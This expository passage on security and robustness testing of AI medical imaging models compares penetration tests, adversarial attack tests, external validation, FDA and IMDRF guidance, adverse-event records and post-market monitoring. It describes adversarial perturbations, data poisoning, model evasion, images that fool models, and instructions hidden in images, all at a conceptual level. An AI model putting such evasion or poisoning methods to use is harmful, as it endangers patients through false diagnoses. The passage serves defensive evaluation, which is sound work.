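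A watermark is a faint signal hidden in an image's pixels. In one version, the scanner adds a fragile pattern that tampering destroys, which can show where someone changed the image. In another, an image generator marks everything it produces. Finding the generator's mark is good evidence that an image is synthetic, but its absence proves little, because an attacker can use a generator that adds no mark. Watermarks also add noise, which is one reason Mirsky and colleagues give for why the medical products they looked at didn't use them. A developer whose model will receive watermarked images should include them in its tests, because the watermark slightly changes every input.

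When an image has neither a signature nor a watermark, software can search it for traces of editing. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that looks for breaks in the noise pattern left by a camera sensor. The unmodified method did not work on their altered CT scans because the calculation that turns X-ray measurements into an image changes the noise.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes between a model that misreads a genuine image and an image that is itself synthetic. Signatures and watermarks address only synthetic or altered images. The X-ray of the patient with plastic balls in his chest from a 1950s operation would have a valid signature, because the machine recorded what was there. So would a child's X-ray sent to a model for adults, or a blurred scan of a patient who moved. The model can misread all of these images, and checking their signatures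 will not reveal the errors.

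## Penetration tests and what they leave untested

Encryption and signatures protect images only if hospitals switch them on and set them up correctly. Hospitals can check this with a penetration test. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the guide, mainly for federal agencies.

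Testers usually look for weaknesses that are worse in combination. For example, a forgotten guest account on a hospital's image viewer may give a tester very little. But if the viewer also keeps the PACS password in a readable file, the two faults together open the whole archive. Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into four phases:

- **Planning:** The testers and the owner agree on rules and goals, and management gives its approval. Nobody tests anything yet.
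- **Discovery:** The testers collect information about the network, list the machines and services they can reach, and compare these with databases of known vulnerabilities.
- **Attack:** The testers try to exploit what they found. Success confirms a weakness that a scanning program could only suspect. It often gives them new information or access, and then they return to discovery.
- **Reporting:** The testers keep logs throughout. Their final report lists the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and explains how to reduce it.

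The guide lists eight kinds of flaw that account for most successful attacks, including insecure settings, programs that don't check their input properly, and files that too many people can change. All eight are faults in software or its configuration. Testers may start as outsiders who know little more than the network's addresses, or as insiders with an employee's or administrator's access.

Penetration testing needs experts and can damage the systems under test, so owners may forbid certain tools or restrict testing to certain hours. Scarfone and colleagues think one penetration test a year may be enough, with cheaper scans in between.

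### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the security evidence that manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a device, including one that contains AI. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) classes the update as "Level 2", a category for minor changes and clarifications. The update was mainly meant to match new rules on quality management. The recommendations are not binding, but US law requires manufacturers of software devices that can connect to the internet to submit cybersecurity information, including a list of software components.

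The FDA recommends four types of security testing:

| Type of test | What the manufacturer should show |
|---|---|
| Security requirements | Each security feature in the design works, and the assumed boundaries of the system are justified |
| Threat mitigation | The protections work against the threats in the manufacturer's threat model |
| Vulnerability testing | How the device handles misuse and malformed or unexpected input, whether small flaws combine into larger ones, and whether the code contains known vulnerabilities or built-in passwords |
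| Penetration testing | What testers found when they tried to discover and exploit weaknesses in the product |

Vulnerability testing includes fuzz testing, in which a tester feeds a program malformed or unexpected data and checks that it responds properly. The word "robustness" also appears in this part of the list, so a vendor's "robustness test" may mean that the software survived damaged files, which is unrelated to robust accuracy.

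A penetration test report should state who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they tested, how long they tested it, what methods they used and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants its original report. Manufacturers should also explain why they left any finding unfixed, and repeat security testing after release, for example once a year.

The FDA recommends assuming that hospital networks are hostile and that an adversary can alter, drop and resend messages. Such an adversary could change images in transit. A manufacturer could respond by testing the model on altered images, or by encrypting and signing the messages without ever running the model. The FDA's list of tests is open-ended, but the tests it names do not include measuring sensitivity or specificity on altered or unfamiliar images. The FDA covers AI model performance in separate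 documents.

### A test in a working hospital

Mirsky and colleagues, whose program added and removed lung cancers in scans well enough to deceive radiologists, also tested whether an intruder could reach a hospital's scans. With the hospital's permission, they ran a penetration test on its radiology department. They put a medical dummy through the CT scanner and intercepted the images on the network.

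The scanner's workstation sent the images twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal viewing service. The other went to the PACS over a connection that used TLS, a standard encryption protocol, but the image data inside was still readable. Someone who checked only the settings might have concluded that the images were safe. Finding this kind of mistake is a good reason to pay for a penetration test. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

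The testers reported the problems to the hospital and its PACS supplier. The supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, replied that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". Some older equipment couldn't handle encryption, and some hospitals wrongly believed that a network without a direct internet connection didn't need it. Other hospitals therefore probably had the same weakness, but one test and one supplier's remark, both from 2019 or earlier, can't establish how common it was.

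The test showed that someone with access to this network could read CT scans, and the researchers report that they could also manipulate them. It could not show how often a model would misread a manipulated scan. The scanned dummy had no disease, and the paper reports no diagnosis of its scan by a radiologist or a model. The experiments with radiologists and the cancer detector used a public collection of scans, not images from the hospital.

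The risk to a patient depends on whether someone wants to alter a scan, gets access to it, and produces a change that deceives whoever reads it. Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated access once, measured deception separately, and had no data on how many people would want to try. Properly encrypting the hospital's traffic would have blocked this route, but it would not have changed the mistakes a model makes on the hospital's unaltered scans.

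### Five premises

The argument that penetration tests leave most model failures unexamined has five premises:

1. Penetration testers look for unauthorised access or faulty code.
2. A harmful image can be a valid file from an authorised user.
3. Judging the model's output requires the correct diagnosis.
4. The failure is an error rate over many images, not one flaw to patch.
5. Failures on unfamiliar images need no attacker.

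Penetration tests usually look for unauthorised access and faulty code, but the definition of a penetration test covers more. Scarfone and colleagues want testers to target exploitable defects in a system's design as well as its implementation, and a model that changes its diagnosis after an invisible change to the image arguably has such a defect. The FDA also defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include weaknesses in human behaviour. A hospital can therefore include the model in the test. However, a conventional test stops once testers have shown that they can replace a stored X-ray, because showing this does not require running the model on the replacement.

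An adversarial image can be a valid file from an authorised user. Suppose a claimant changes every pixel of a chest X-ray by at most 0.01, leaving the header correct and all pixel values in the normal range. The FDA recommends checking that incoming data is unmodified, follows the expected format and, where appropriate, stays within safe limits. The X-ray passes the format and range checks, and it also passes the modification check if the claimant altered it before it was digitally signed. The FDA notes that cryptographic authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity".

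The claimant arguably had permission to send an X-ray but not to alter it. The FDA's definition of a threat includes unauthorised modification of information, so this fraud can count as a security problem, but it involves no break-in for a penetration tester to reproduce. If a nurse sends a child's X-ray to a model meant for adults, no information has been modified, so that part of the definition does not apply.

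A penetration tester usually knows at once whether an attack worked, because a stolen password either opens the archive or doesn't. But if a pneumothorax model returns a score of 0.30, the tester can't tell whether that is an error without knowing whether the patient has a pneumothorax.

Testers can find some errors without knowing the diagnosis. For example, a tester can store the same X-ray twice, once with high pixel values meaning white and once with high values meaning black, and correctly set the header field that records which is used. The two scores should match. If one is 0.62 and the other 0.08, the software is probably ignoring the field. Comparing scores before and after a faint perturbation doesn't require a diagnosis either. But these checks measure only consistency, so a model that misses the same pneumothorax both times will pass. To measure sensitivity and specificity, testers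 need images with confirmed diagnoses, which a security firm is unlikely to have.

A single successful break-in proves that a system has a way in, but a single missed pneumothorax proves very little about an imaging model, since even a good model misses some. Testers therefore need to measure how often the model fails. The same is true of adversarial attacks. Attacks fooled both the standard and the adversarially trained models of Mouton and colleagues, but fooled the adversarially trained ones far less often. A tester who stopped after the first success would have missed the difference.

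Repairing a model also differs from patching a software vulnerability. The FDA recommends that manufacturers track what share of identified vulnerabilities they have patched and how long each patch took. It isn't clear how to apply these measures to a model that finds only 60% of small pneumothoraces. Retraining might raise this to 75% but cause more false alarms, which would help some patients and create a new problem for others.

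There are exceptions, such as an ignored header field, which is an ordinary software fault that a programmer can fix. The adversarial patches made by Finlayson and colleagues are close to a conventional exploit, because the same patch worked on almost any image. Even so, the remedy would probably be retraining or a new check on incoming images, followed by another measurement of the error rate. Some conventional attacks, such as those that depend on precise timing, also succeed only some of the time, so a success rate is not unique to attacks on AI.

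Penetration tests can miss failures that involve no attacker. Their strongest premise is that there is an attacker, because testers begin by asking what a hostile person would do. This premise also affects how people estimate risk. The FDA says past data cannot be used to calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. But a hospital can often estimate how frequently accidental failures occur.

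Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 15% of them at the bedside, and 2% of the bedside X-rays, or 60, show a pneumothorax. If the model's sensitivity is 80% on ordinary X-rays but 60% on bedside ones, it misses 12 more cases a year than it would at 80% on both. We can't make a comparable calculation of how many X-rays a disgruntled administrator will alter.

The FDA treats safety risk management and security risk management as separate but connected processes, so testers can reasonably leave accidental failures out of a penetration test. Because the test omits these failures, a good security report is not evidence that the model is safe.

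Attackers can also deliberately trigger failures that normally happen by accident. The FDA gives the example of a software anomaly that a clinician occasionally triggers by accident. The manufacturer may accept it because it is rare, but an attacker might find a way to trigger it continuously. Similarly, an insider who knows that a model fails on images with black and white reversed could send it such images. Security testers therefore have good reason to read the results of external validation and scenario tests.

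A clean penetration test is evidence that certain people would struggle to reach the images, the model or its settings, but not that the model reads properly delivered images correctly.

### Objections from security practice

Some security firms now sell adversarial tests of models as "AI penetration testing". The definition given by Scarfone and colleagues is broad enough to allow the name, and a hospital that orders one may get a sound adversarial test. In that case, this section's argument applies only to conventional penetration tests. But the name doesn't tell the buyer which kind the firm did. The statements of scope and methods that the FDA recommends are more useful. If the scope lists only servers, accounts and network services, the test did not include the model. If it lists the model, the report should give the perturbation budget, the number of images with confirmed diagnoses,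 and the sensitivity and specificity under attack at the threshold in use. Even this test would not show how the model performs on images from a new scanner or of a rare disease.

Fuzz testing can use unexpected data as well as malformed data. A tester might send a CT scan with missing slices, a header with an impossible image size, or a file that ends too early, and could add a blank image or a knee X-ray. It is difficult to decide what counts as a failure. Automated tools typically look for crashes and error messages. A pneumothorax model that gives a knee X-ray a score of 0.04 causes neither, so the tool records a success. If clinicians decide beforehand that the device must refuse the knee X-ray, the tester can use the same file to detect the failure, but this is then a scenario test.

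The most practical objection is that access controls block many manipulations regardless of the model's weaknesses. Properly encrypted and authenticated connections would have prevented the kind of interception that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated. The FDA recommends giving each user only the access their work requires, which could stop a radiographer's account from changing the operating threshold. These measures also help prevent attackers from adding tumours to images or removing them, even when the attackers are skilled. A hospital with unencrypted images and widely shared passwords should probably fix those problems before paying for an elaborate attack test.

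Access controls work less well against people who need access to do their jobs. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks in healthcare to insiders. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a third party could process and analyse the original images so that neither the hospital nor the insurer could change them, but they admit that introducing such a system everywhere would be very hard. Hospital software changes slowly, so a weakness found in a penetration test may remain long after the test is reported. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that converting to a newer set of diagnosis codes cost major health centres up to $20 million each and took up to 15 years.

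### Simpler ways to cause harm

An intruder who can alter an X-ray can also delete it, switch the names of two patients, or lock the whole archive and demand money. The FDA mentions a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go to another hospital. An outsider who only wants to disrupt care or extort money has little need to calculate an adversarial perturbation, since none of these attacks requires one.

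Some attackers need their changes to go unnoticed. Mirsky and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. Others might sabotage a competitor's research, or add a tumour to a politician's scan to make them withdraw from an election. The false diagnosis can work even if doctors never treat it, since the news alone may change what the person does. But these attackers generally need to deceive a doctor, so a visible, realistic tumour would serve them better than a faint perturbation that affects only the model.

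The best answer to the objection comes from Finlayson and colleagues, who focus on people who submit images legitimately. Deleting an image or shutting down the hospital would not get such people paid. They need the model to accept the image and give a particular answer. The paper describes several people or organisations that might want this:

- A dermatologist who earns money from each operation might alter photographs of harmless moles if an insurer required a model to confirm that surgery was necessary.
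- A company testing a cancer drug might alter scans if a model measured whether the tumours had shrunk. One study the paper cites put the median revenue from a cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion four years after approval.
- An insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic eye disease might alter mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

Fraud is a real motive for attacking these models. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. But the dermatologist did not need to fool a model, and many dishonest providers would probably still find it easier to exaggerate a diagnosis on the bill. Finlayson and colleagues consider such exaggeration arguably an adversarial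 attack on the systems that decide payments. Altering images becomes attractive only when payment depends on a model's output and insurers check for easier kinds of fraud.

Mirsky and colleagues note that people who edit their own scans to claim insurance money can receive very large payouts, and that a small clinic would be an easier target for them than a hospital. The fraudster might have to break into the clinic's system, and a penetration test could reveal the way in. By contrast, the dermatologist, the drug company and the insurer already handle the images as part of their work, so their frauds could remain possible even if testers found every technical weakness in the receiving system.

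### Which test finds which failure

Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to combine techniques because no single technique gives a complete picture of security. A hospital that also wants to know about a model's errors needs a wider combination. In the table, the penetration test is a conventional one and the scenario test is based on a good catalogue. "Partly" means a test finds the failure only in some cases, for example if the tester thought to include it or the other hospital's images happen to contain it.

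| Failure | Penetration test | Malformed-file test | Attack test | External validation | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder can alter stored images | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| An ordinary staff account can change the operating threshold | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A damaged file crashes the device | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| The software ignores a header field and reverses black and white | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
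| The device accepts a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| A faint perturbation reverses the diagnosis | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The model follows an instruction hidden in an image | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Sensitivity falls on another hospital's scanner | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| The threshold is unsuitable for local patients | No | No | No | Yes | No |
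| The model uses chest drains as a shortcut | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| The model misses a rare form of the disease | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |

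## Records from devices in use, regulatory files and rules on testing

Once a device is on sale, most public evidence about its failures comes from the people who make and use it. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

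### Which devices fill the database

The figure of over 80% for data acquisition problems that Mitra and colleagues cite mostly reflects devices that captured no data, rather than models that received bad images. The analysis behind it covers 266 reports on 25 devices, from January 2015 to October 2021, and 184 of those reports (69%) concern a single model of mammography machine. In 203 of the 218 data problems, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical or electrical faults, such as an arm of the machine moving on its own or a part overheating. Only 15 of the 266 reports (6%) described captured data that contained errors, such as a scan with artefacts or with a portion cut off.

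If all 184 mammography reports were data problems, then data problems account for 34 of the 82 reports on the other 24 devices, or 41%. The 80% figure therefore mostly reflects one machine's hardware and is poor evidence about how models cope with degraded images. The researchers blamed the algorithm in 25 reports. Eighteen reports involved mistakes in using a device, and 10 of those involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the other 248.

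*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a list of 823 devices. A system that identifies microorganisms accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, so 63% of the reports came from two products that don't read medical images. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product categories in its own table add up to only 776 reports, or 82%.

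Mitra and colleagues counted over 1,460 reports for 2015 to 2024. Radiology accounted for about 39% of these reports, though it has over three quarters of the devices. The most commonly recorded problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, which concerned only 36 of 691 devices. The totals differ so much at least partly because each team used its own list of devices.

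A buyer can't rank products by their number of reports. MAUDE does not record how often hospitals use each device, and Babic and colleagues point out that a manufacturer with many reports may simply be diligent about sending them. One remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

### Failures on poor or unusual images

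Some records describe imaging software that gave a wrong result on a difficult image. HeartFlow's program uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are reducing the blood supply to the heart. Mitra and colleagues list a 2018 report that attributed potential false negatives from this program to poor image quality and uncertain anatomy. They found several similar reports between 2018 and 2024.

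The cause of a wrong result is often hard to establish. One of the 266 reports concerns a patient who had had a heart attack. The first analysis gave values of 0.83 and 0.92 for two arteries, which suggested no significant problem, and a second gave less than 0.50 and 0.74. The patient then needed an emergency procedure. The researchers classed this as an algorithm error. Babic and colleagues describe a 2019 case in which a patient had severe chest pain and an earlier negative result turned out to be false. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. A hospital that sees only the wrong result can't tell whether a weak model, a blurred scan or a human error caused it.

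Unusual settings can also hide a disease. In one report, a user had replaced the manufacturer's imaging settings on an ultrasound machine with their own. The scan did not show that a heart valve was leaking badly, and the patient later died. It is unclear how much the delay in treatment contributed to the death, or whether a model misread anything, because the signs of the leak may never have appeared in the image.

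Recalls are another source. Mitra and colleagues describe a recall of 828 CT scanners whose software faults could produce artefacts or mislabel image orientation. A model given a mislabelled scan could report a finding on the wrong side of the body, a situation listed in the edge-case catalogue above. The recall notice describes a possible misdiagnosis but does not establish that one occurred.

The clearest example of distribution shift in these sources comes from a widely used model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records rather than images. When researchers tested it at a hospital, its AUROC was 0.63, while the manufacturer had claimed at least 0.73. They found this by comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes of a large group of patients, not by reading adverse-event reports.

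### Why an absence of reported attacks is weak evidence

The classification of the 266 reports has no category for deliberate attacks and describes none. Neither Mitra and colleagues nor Babic and colleagues highlight a confirmed adversarial attack on an imaging model. The closest cases they highlight are recalls of insulin pumps because of weaknesses that an intruder might have exploited. One of these recalls affected over 90,000 users.

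Mitra and colleagues found that 11 of 15 devices were open to false data. This finding concerns opportunities for attack, and it rests partly on guesses about what kind of model 8 of the 15 devices contained, because the manufacturers had not published that information.

An attack would probably leave little trace in MAUDE. A faint perturbation doesn't change how an X-ray looks, so a radiologist who notices a wrong output has good reason to blame the model rather than suspect an attack. If a dishonest provider deceives an insurer's model, the device works as designed and nobody may be injured, so there may be nothing to report. If people recognised and reported one attack in a hundred, there would be a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of ten attacks appeared in the database. The true reporting rate is unknown, so the number of attacks can't be estimated from an absence of reports.

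Failures from shift are also easy to miss. If a model detects fewer cases on bedside X-rays, as in the earlier example, each miss looks like the occasional error that any model makes. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease when only 30 are ill. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, but across the group the model is badly calibrated. Problems can also go unreported. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung that the model missed will write the correct report without recording the model's miss, and doctors may stop paying attention to a product they find useless without telling anyone.

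Missing details make it harder to find patterns in reported failures. All 943 reports in the collection lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, so an investigator could not use them to check whether errors had increased at one hospital after it replaced a scanner. Manufacturers wrote most of the 266 reports in the older study, and its researchers could not verify them independently.

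### What a public summary can prove

The FDA also publishes summaries of most of the applications it approves. Mitra and colleagues read them to see how manufacturers had assessed security risks. For over 65% of the machine-learning devices, the summary either gave no assessment method or described one the researchers considered inadequate. Summaries first mentioned security risk assessments in 2014 and have done so more often since.

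The 65% combines findings of inadequate assessment with findings of no published assessment, but a manufacturer that published nothing may have done a thorough assessment. The standard for "inadequate" is also strict, because Mitra and colleagues consider existing methods insufficient for devices that exchange data with other equipment. A manufacturer could therefore follow accepted practice and still fall short. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no published safety assessment results for 71.8% of devices and no published bias assessment results for 91.3%, but some of these assessments may also have been done and not published.

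In 2025, Diab and Lotter distinguished between how rigorous a validation is and how much of it is published. For example, one manufacturer might test its pneumothorax model at ten hospitals and summarise the study in a sentence, while another tests on 50 X-rays from a single hospital and publishes every detail. Anyone who scores the summaries for completeness will rank the second manufacturer higher, although its evidence is much weaker.

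In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) analysed the applications for radiology devices and concluded that gaps in testing make oversight by clinicians necessary. Outside researchers can normally read only the published part of an application, so some of the missing tests may have been done but not published. Oversight is sensible in either case, since a hospital can't rely on a test whose results it hasn't seen.

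A product's FDA summary shows that the agency authorised it for a stated use and what evidence the manufacturer put on record. If the summary reports a sensitivity of 90% on 300 scans from three hospitals, a buyer can check whether those hospitals used similar scanners and treated similar patients. The manufacturer may have run tests that the summary doesn't mention, and the summary is weak evidence about later versions of the software. A buyer who finds nothing about attacks or unfamiliar scanners should ask the manufacturer for the full test report.

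FDA authorisation does not guarantee that a device has had rigorous clinical testing. Kim (2026) reports that 96% of AI-enabled devices reached the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA judges a new device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde objects that the older device may itself lack rigorous clinical testing, so the gap in evidence can pass from one product to the next. The FDA's rules do not require the older device to contain AI, provided that the new one has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

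### What regulators ask manufacturers to test

The FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as a draft for comment on 7 January 2025. The draft recommends what manufacturers should include in an application, and these recommendations would not be binding even in a final version. It also restates some binding duties under existing law. Manufacturers must run a quality system that manages risk, in addition to the reporting and cybersecurity duties described earlier.

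The FDA gives seven examples of AI risks that a cyberattack could cause or worsen. The right-hand column applies each one to the pneumothorax device.

| Risk | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add X-rays with false labels to the training data |
| Model inversion or stealing | Submit many X-rays and use the scores to copy the model or infer details about it |
| Model evasion | Alter an X-ray so that the model misses the collapsed lung |
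| Data leakage | Obtain patients' images from the training data or from daily use |
| Overfitting | Make the model fit its training data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered images |
| Model bias | Distort the training data so that the model does worse for one group of patients |
| Performance drift | Shift the incoming images slightly over several months, so that accuracy declines |

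Model evasion is the use of adversarial examples. Overfitting, bias and drift also arise without an attacker, and external validation is more likely to reveal them than a security test is.

Manufacturers should explain why their cybersecurity testing is appropriate for the model's risks. The FDA names malformed-input testing and penetration testing as a minimum, but neither normally measures how often an altered image reverses a diagnosis. A manufacturer that lists model evasion as a risk would therefore have trouble justifying these two tests alone, though the FDA does not explicitly ask for a third. The cybersecurity recommendations contain no attack method, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

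The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks on incoming images to reduce the risk of evasion. It warns that adversarial training can reduce ordinary performance, as it did in several of the experiments described earlier, and wants manufacturers to explain how they handled the trade-off. But unless the attack and its budget are stated, a manufacturer can report the loss in performance without showing how much protection the training provided.

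The recommendations on clinical performance are more specific. Manufacturers should set success criteria before the study, test on independent data, and report results by hospital, by equipment, and by patients' sex, age, race and ethnicity. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result only if the manufacturer makes a claim about that subgroup. Otherwise "reasonable numbers" are enough. For imaging devices that help a doctor decide, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. Where the risk justifies it, the FDA also wants manufacturers to assess robustness to foreseeable changes in images and conditions of use. The manufacturer chooses which changes to test and sets the pass mark, but has to give clinical reasons for the success criteria.

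Regulators from several countries coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, a draft dated 7 April 2026, is explicitly neither regulation nor guidance. It lists out-of-distribution inputs and data drift among the risks that manufacturers should manage, and mentions model evasion as a threat. Manufacturers are expected to choose their own measures and acceptance thresholds. The cybersecurity section recommends controls such as encryption and anomaly detection but does not specify an attack test, attack budget or pass mark.

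IMDRF accepts that synthetic images can help with rare diseases but questions whether they can adequately replace human data in validation. A manufacturer that tests its device on edited X-rays should therefore record how it made them and justify their use.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Manufacturers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. Although the article is binding law, it doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI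 in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

A single pass mark would probably work poorly, because an ε of 0.02 may suit a test of one device and make no sense for another, and no pixel budget would cover an instruction hidden in an image. A fixed mark could also encourage manufacturers to train for the official attack. Regulators could instead require every manufacturer to report the attack, the budget, and the sensitivity and specificity under attack, without setting a minimum. Buyers could then at least compare products that had undergone the same test.

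### Monitoring without diagnoses

A device can pass every test before release and perform worse later because a hospital replaces a scanner or starts to treat different patients. The FDA recommends that manufacturers have a plan to detect such changes, but generally doesn't require the plan in applications through the 510(k) route, which nearly all devices take. It can require monitoring for new types of device and for devices that go through premarket approval, its most demanding route.

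Manufacturers can detect some of the changes the FDA wants them to watch for without knowing the correct diagnoses. Software can record the make of the scanner, the patient's age, and the share of X-rays from portable machines. It can also track average brightness and noise, missing header fields, duplicate files, and how often an OOD detector raises an alert. If the share of portable X-rays rises from 15% to 40% in a week, staff can investigate before they know whether the model has made more mistakes.

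The model's outputs are also informative, especially its score distribution and the share of scans it flags. If a new machine halves every score, as in the earlier example, the model stops flagging scans almost immediately. Alerts from the sepsis model more than doubled in the weeks after hospitals admitted their first COVID-19 patients. The increase was easy to see, but finding out how many of the additional alerts were wrong required information about the patients.

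The table shows why a count of flags isn't enough. Each row describes 1,000 invented patients.

| Situation | Flagged, with pneumothorax | Flagged, without | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 170 |
| New scanner, worse performance | 60 of 100 | 110 of 900 | 170 |
| More patients ill, same performance | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 240 |

With the new scanner, the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, so it misses twice as many cases, but the number of flags stays the same. When more patients are ill, flags rise by 41% although the model works as well as before. A monitoring system that tracks only the number of flags would miss the fall in sensitivity and raise a false alarm in the second case. Recording the scanner's make would reveal the change of scanner, but not its effect on sensitivity.

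Another signal is how often radiologists overrule the model. A rise may mean the model has become worse, while a fall may mean that it has improved or that radiologists have come to trust it too much. IMDRF lists such over-reliance as a risk that can develop over time and may not be detectable in testing or early use.

### Monitoring with follow-up diagnoses

Sensitivity, specificity and calibration can only be measured against diagnoses. The radiologist's report is the easiest source to obtain, but a radiologist who has seen the model's output may have followed it, so the model appears to be right partly because it influenced the report. Later CT scans and treatment records are more independent, but they take longer to arrive, and many patients never have a second scan.

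Missed cases are the hardest to count. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax and the model flags 80. Radiologists find 10 of the other 20 on their own, and nobody ever diagnoses the last 10. The hospital's records then contain only 90 cases, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 89% instead of 80%. To estimate how many cases were missed, a second radiologist who hasn't seen the model's output can read a random sample of unflagged X-rays, but this takes a lot of work when the disease is rare. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, and the model's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%, the second radiologist has to read an average of about 220 unflagged X-rays to find one missed case.

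Small numbers also delay the discovery of a problem. The hospital in the earlier example sees 60 pneumothoraces a year on bedside X-rays, or five a month. Each month, a model with 80% sensitivity would miss about one and a model with 60% sensitivity about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. After a year, the weaker model would have found about 36 of the 60, and the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be about 48% to 72%, which rules out 80%. Manufacturers can find such problems sooner by pooling results from several hospitals, provided they keep the results for each scanner type separate.

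Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months. Each update would cover important changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use the device, and would include checks on whether similar patients get similar results. They suggest adversarial attacks as one way to check this. The updates would provide information that reports about individual patients can't. However, Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the patients or images may change without the manufacturer's knowledge. The hospital usually knows first when it buys a scanner or opens a new clinic, so the updates would work only if hospitals told manufacturers about such changes.

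Even good monitoring may not reveal why performance fell. IMDRF warns that people may mistake damage from poisoned data for natural drift. If sensitivity drops, the hospital needs to keep the original images, scores, software version and a record of who changed the settings. Investigators can then run the old and new software versions on the same images and check whether the stored files still match those that left the scanner.
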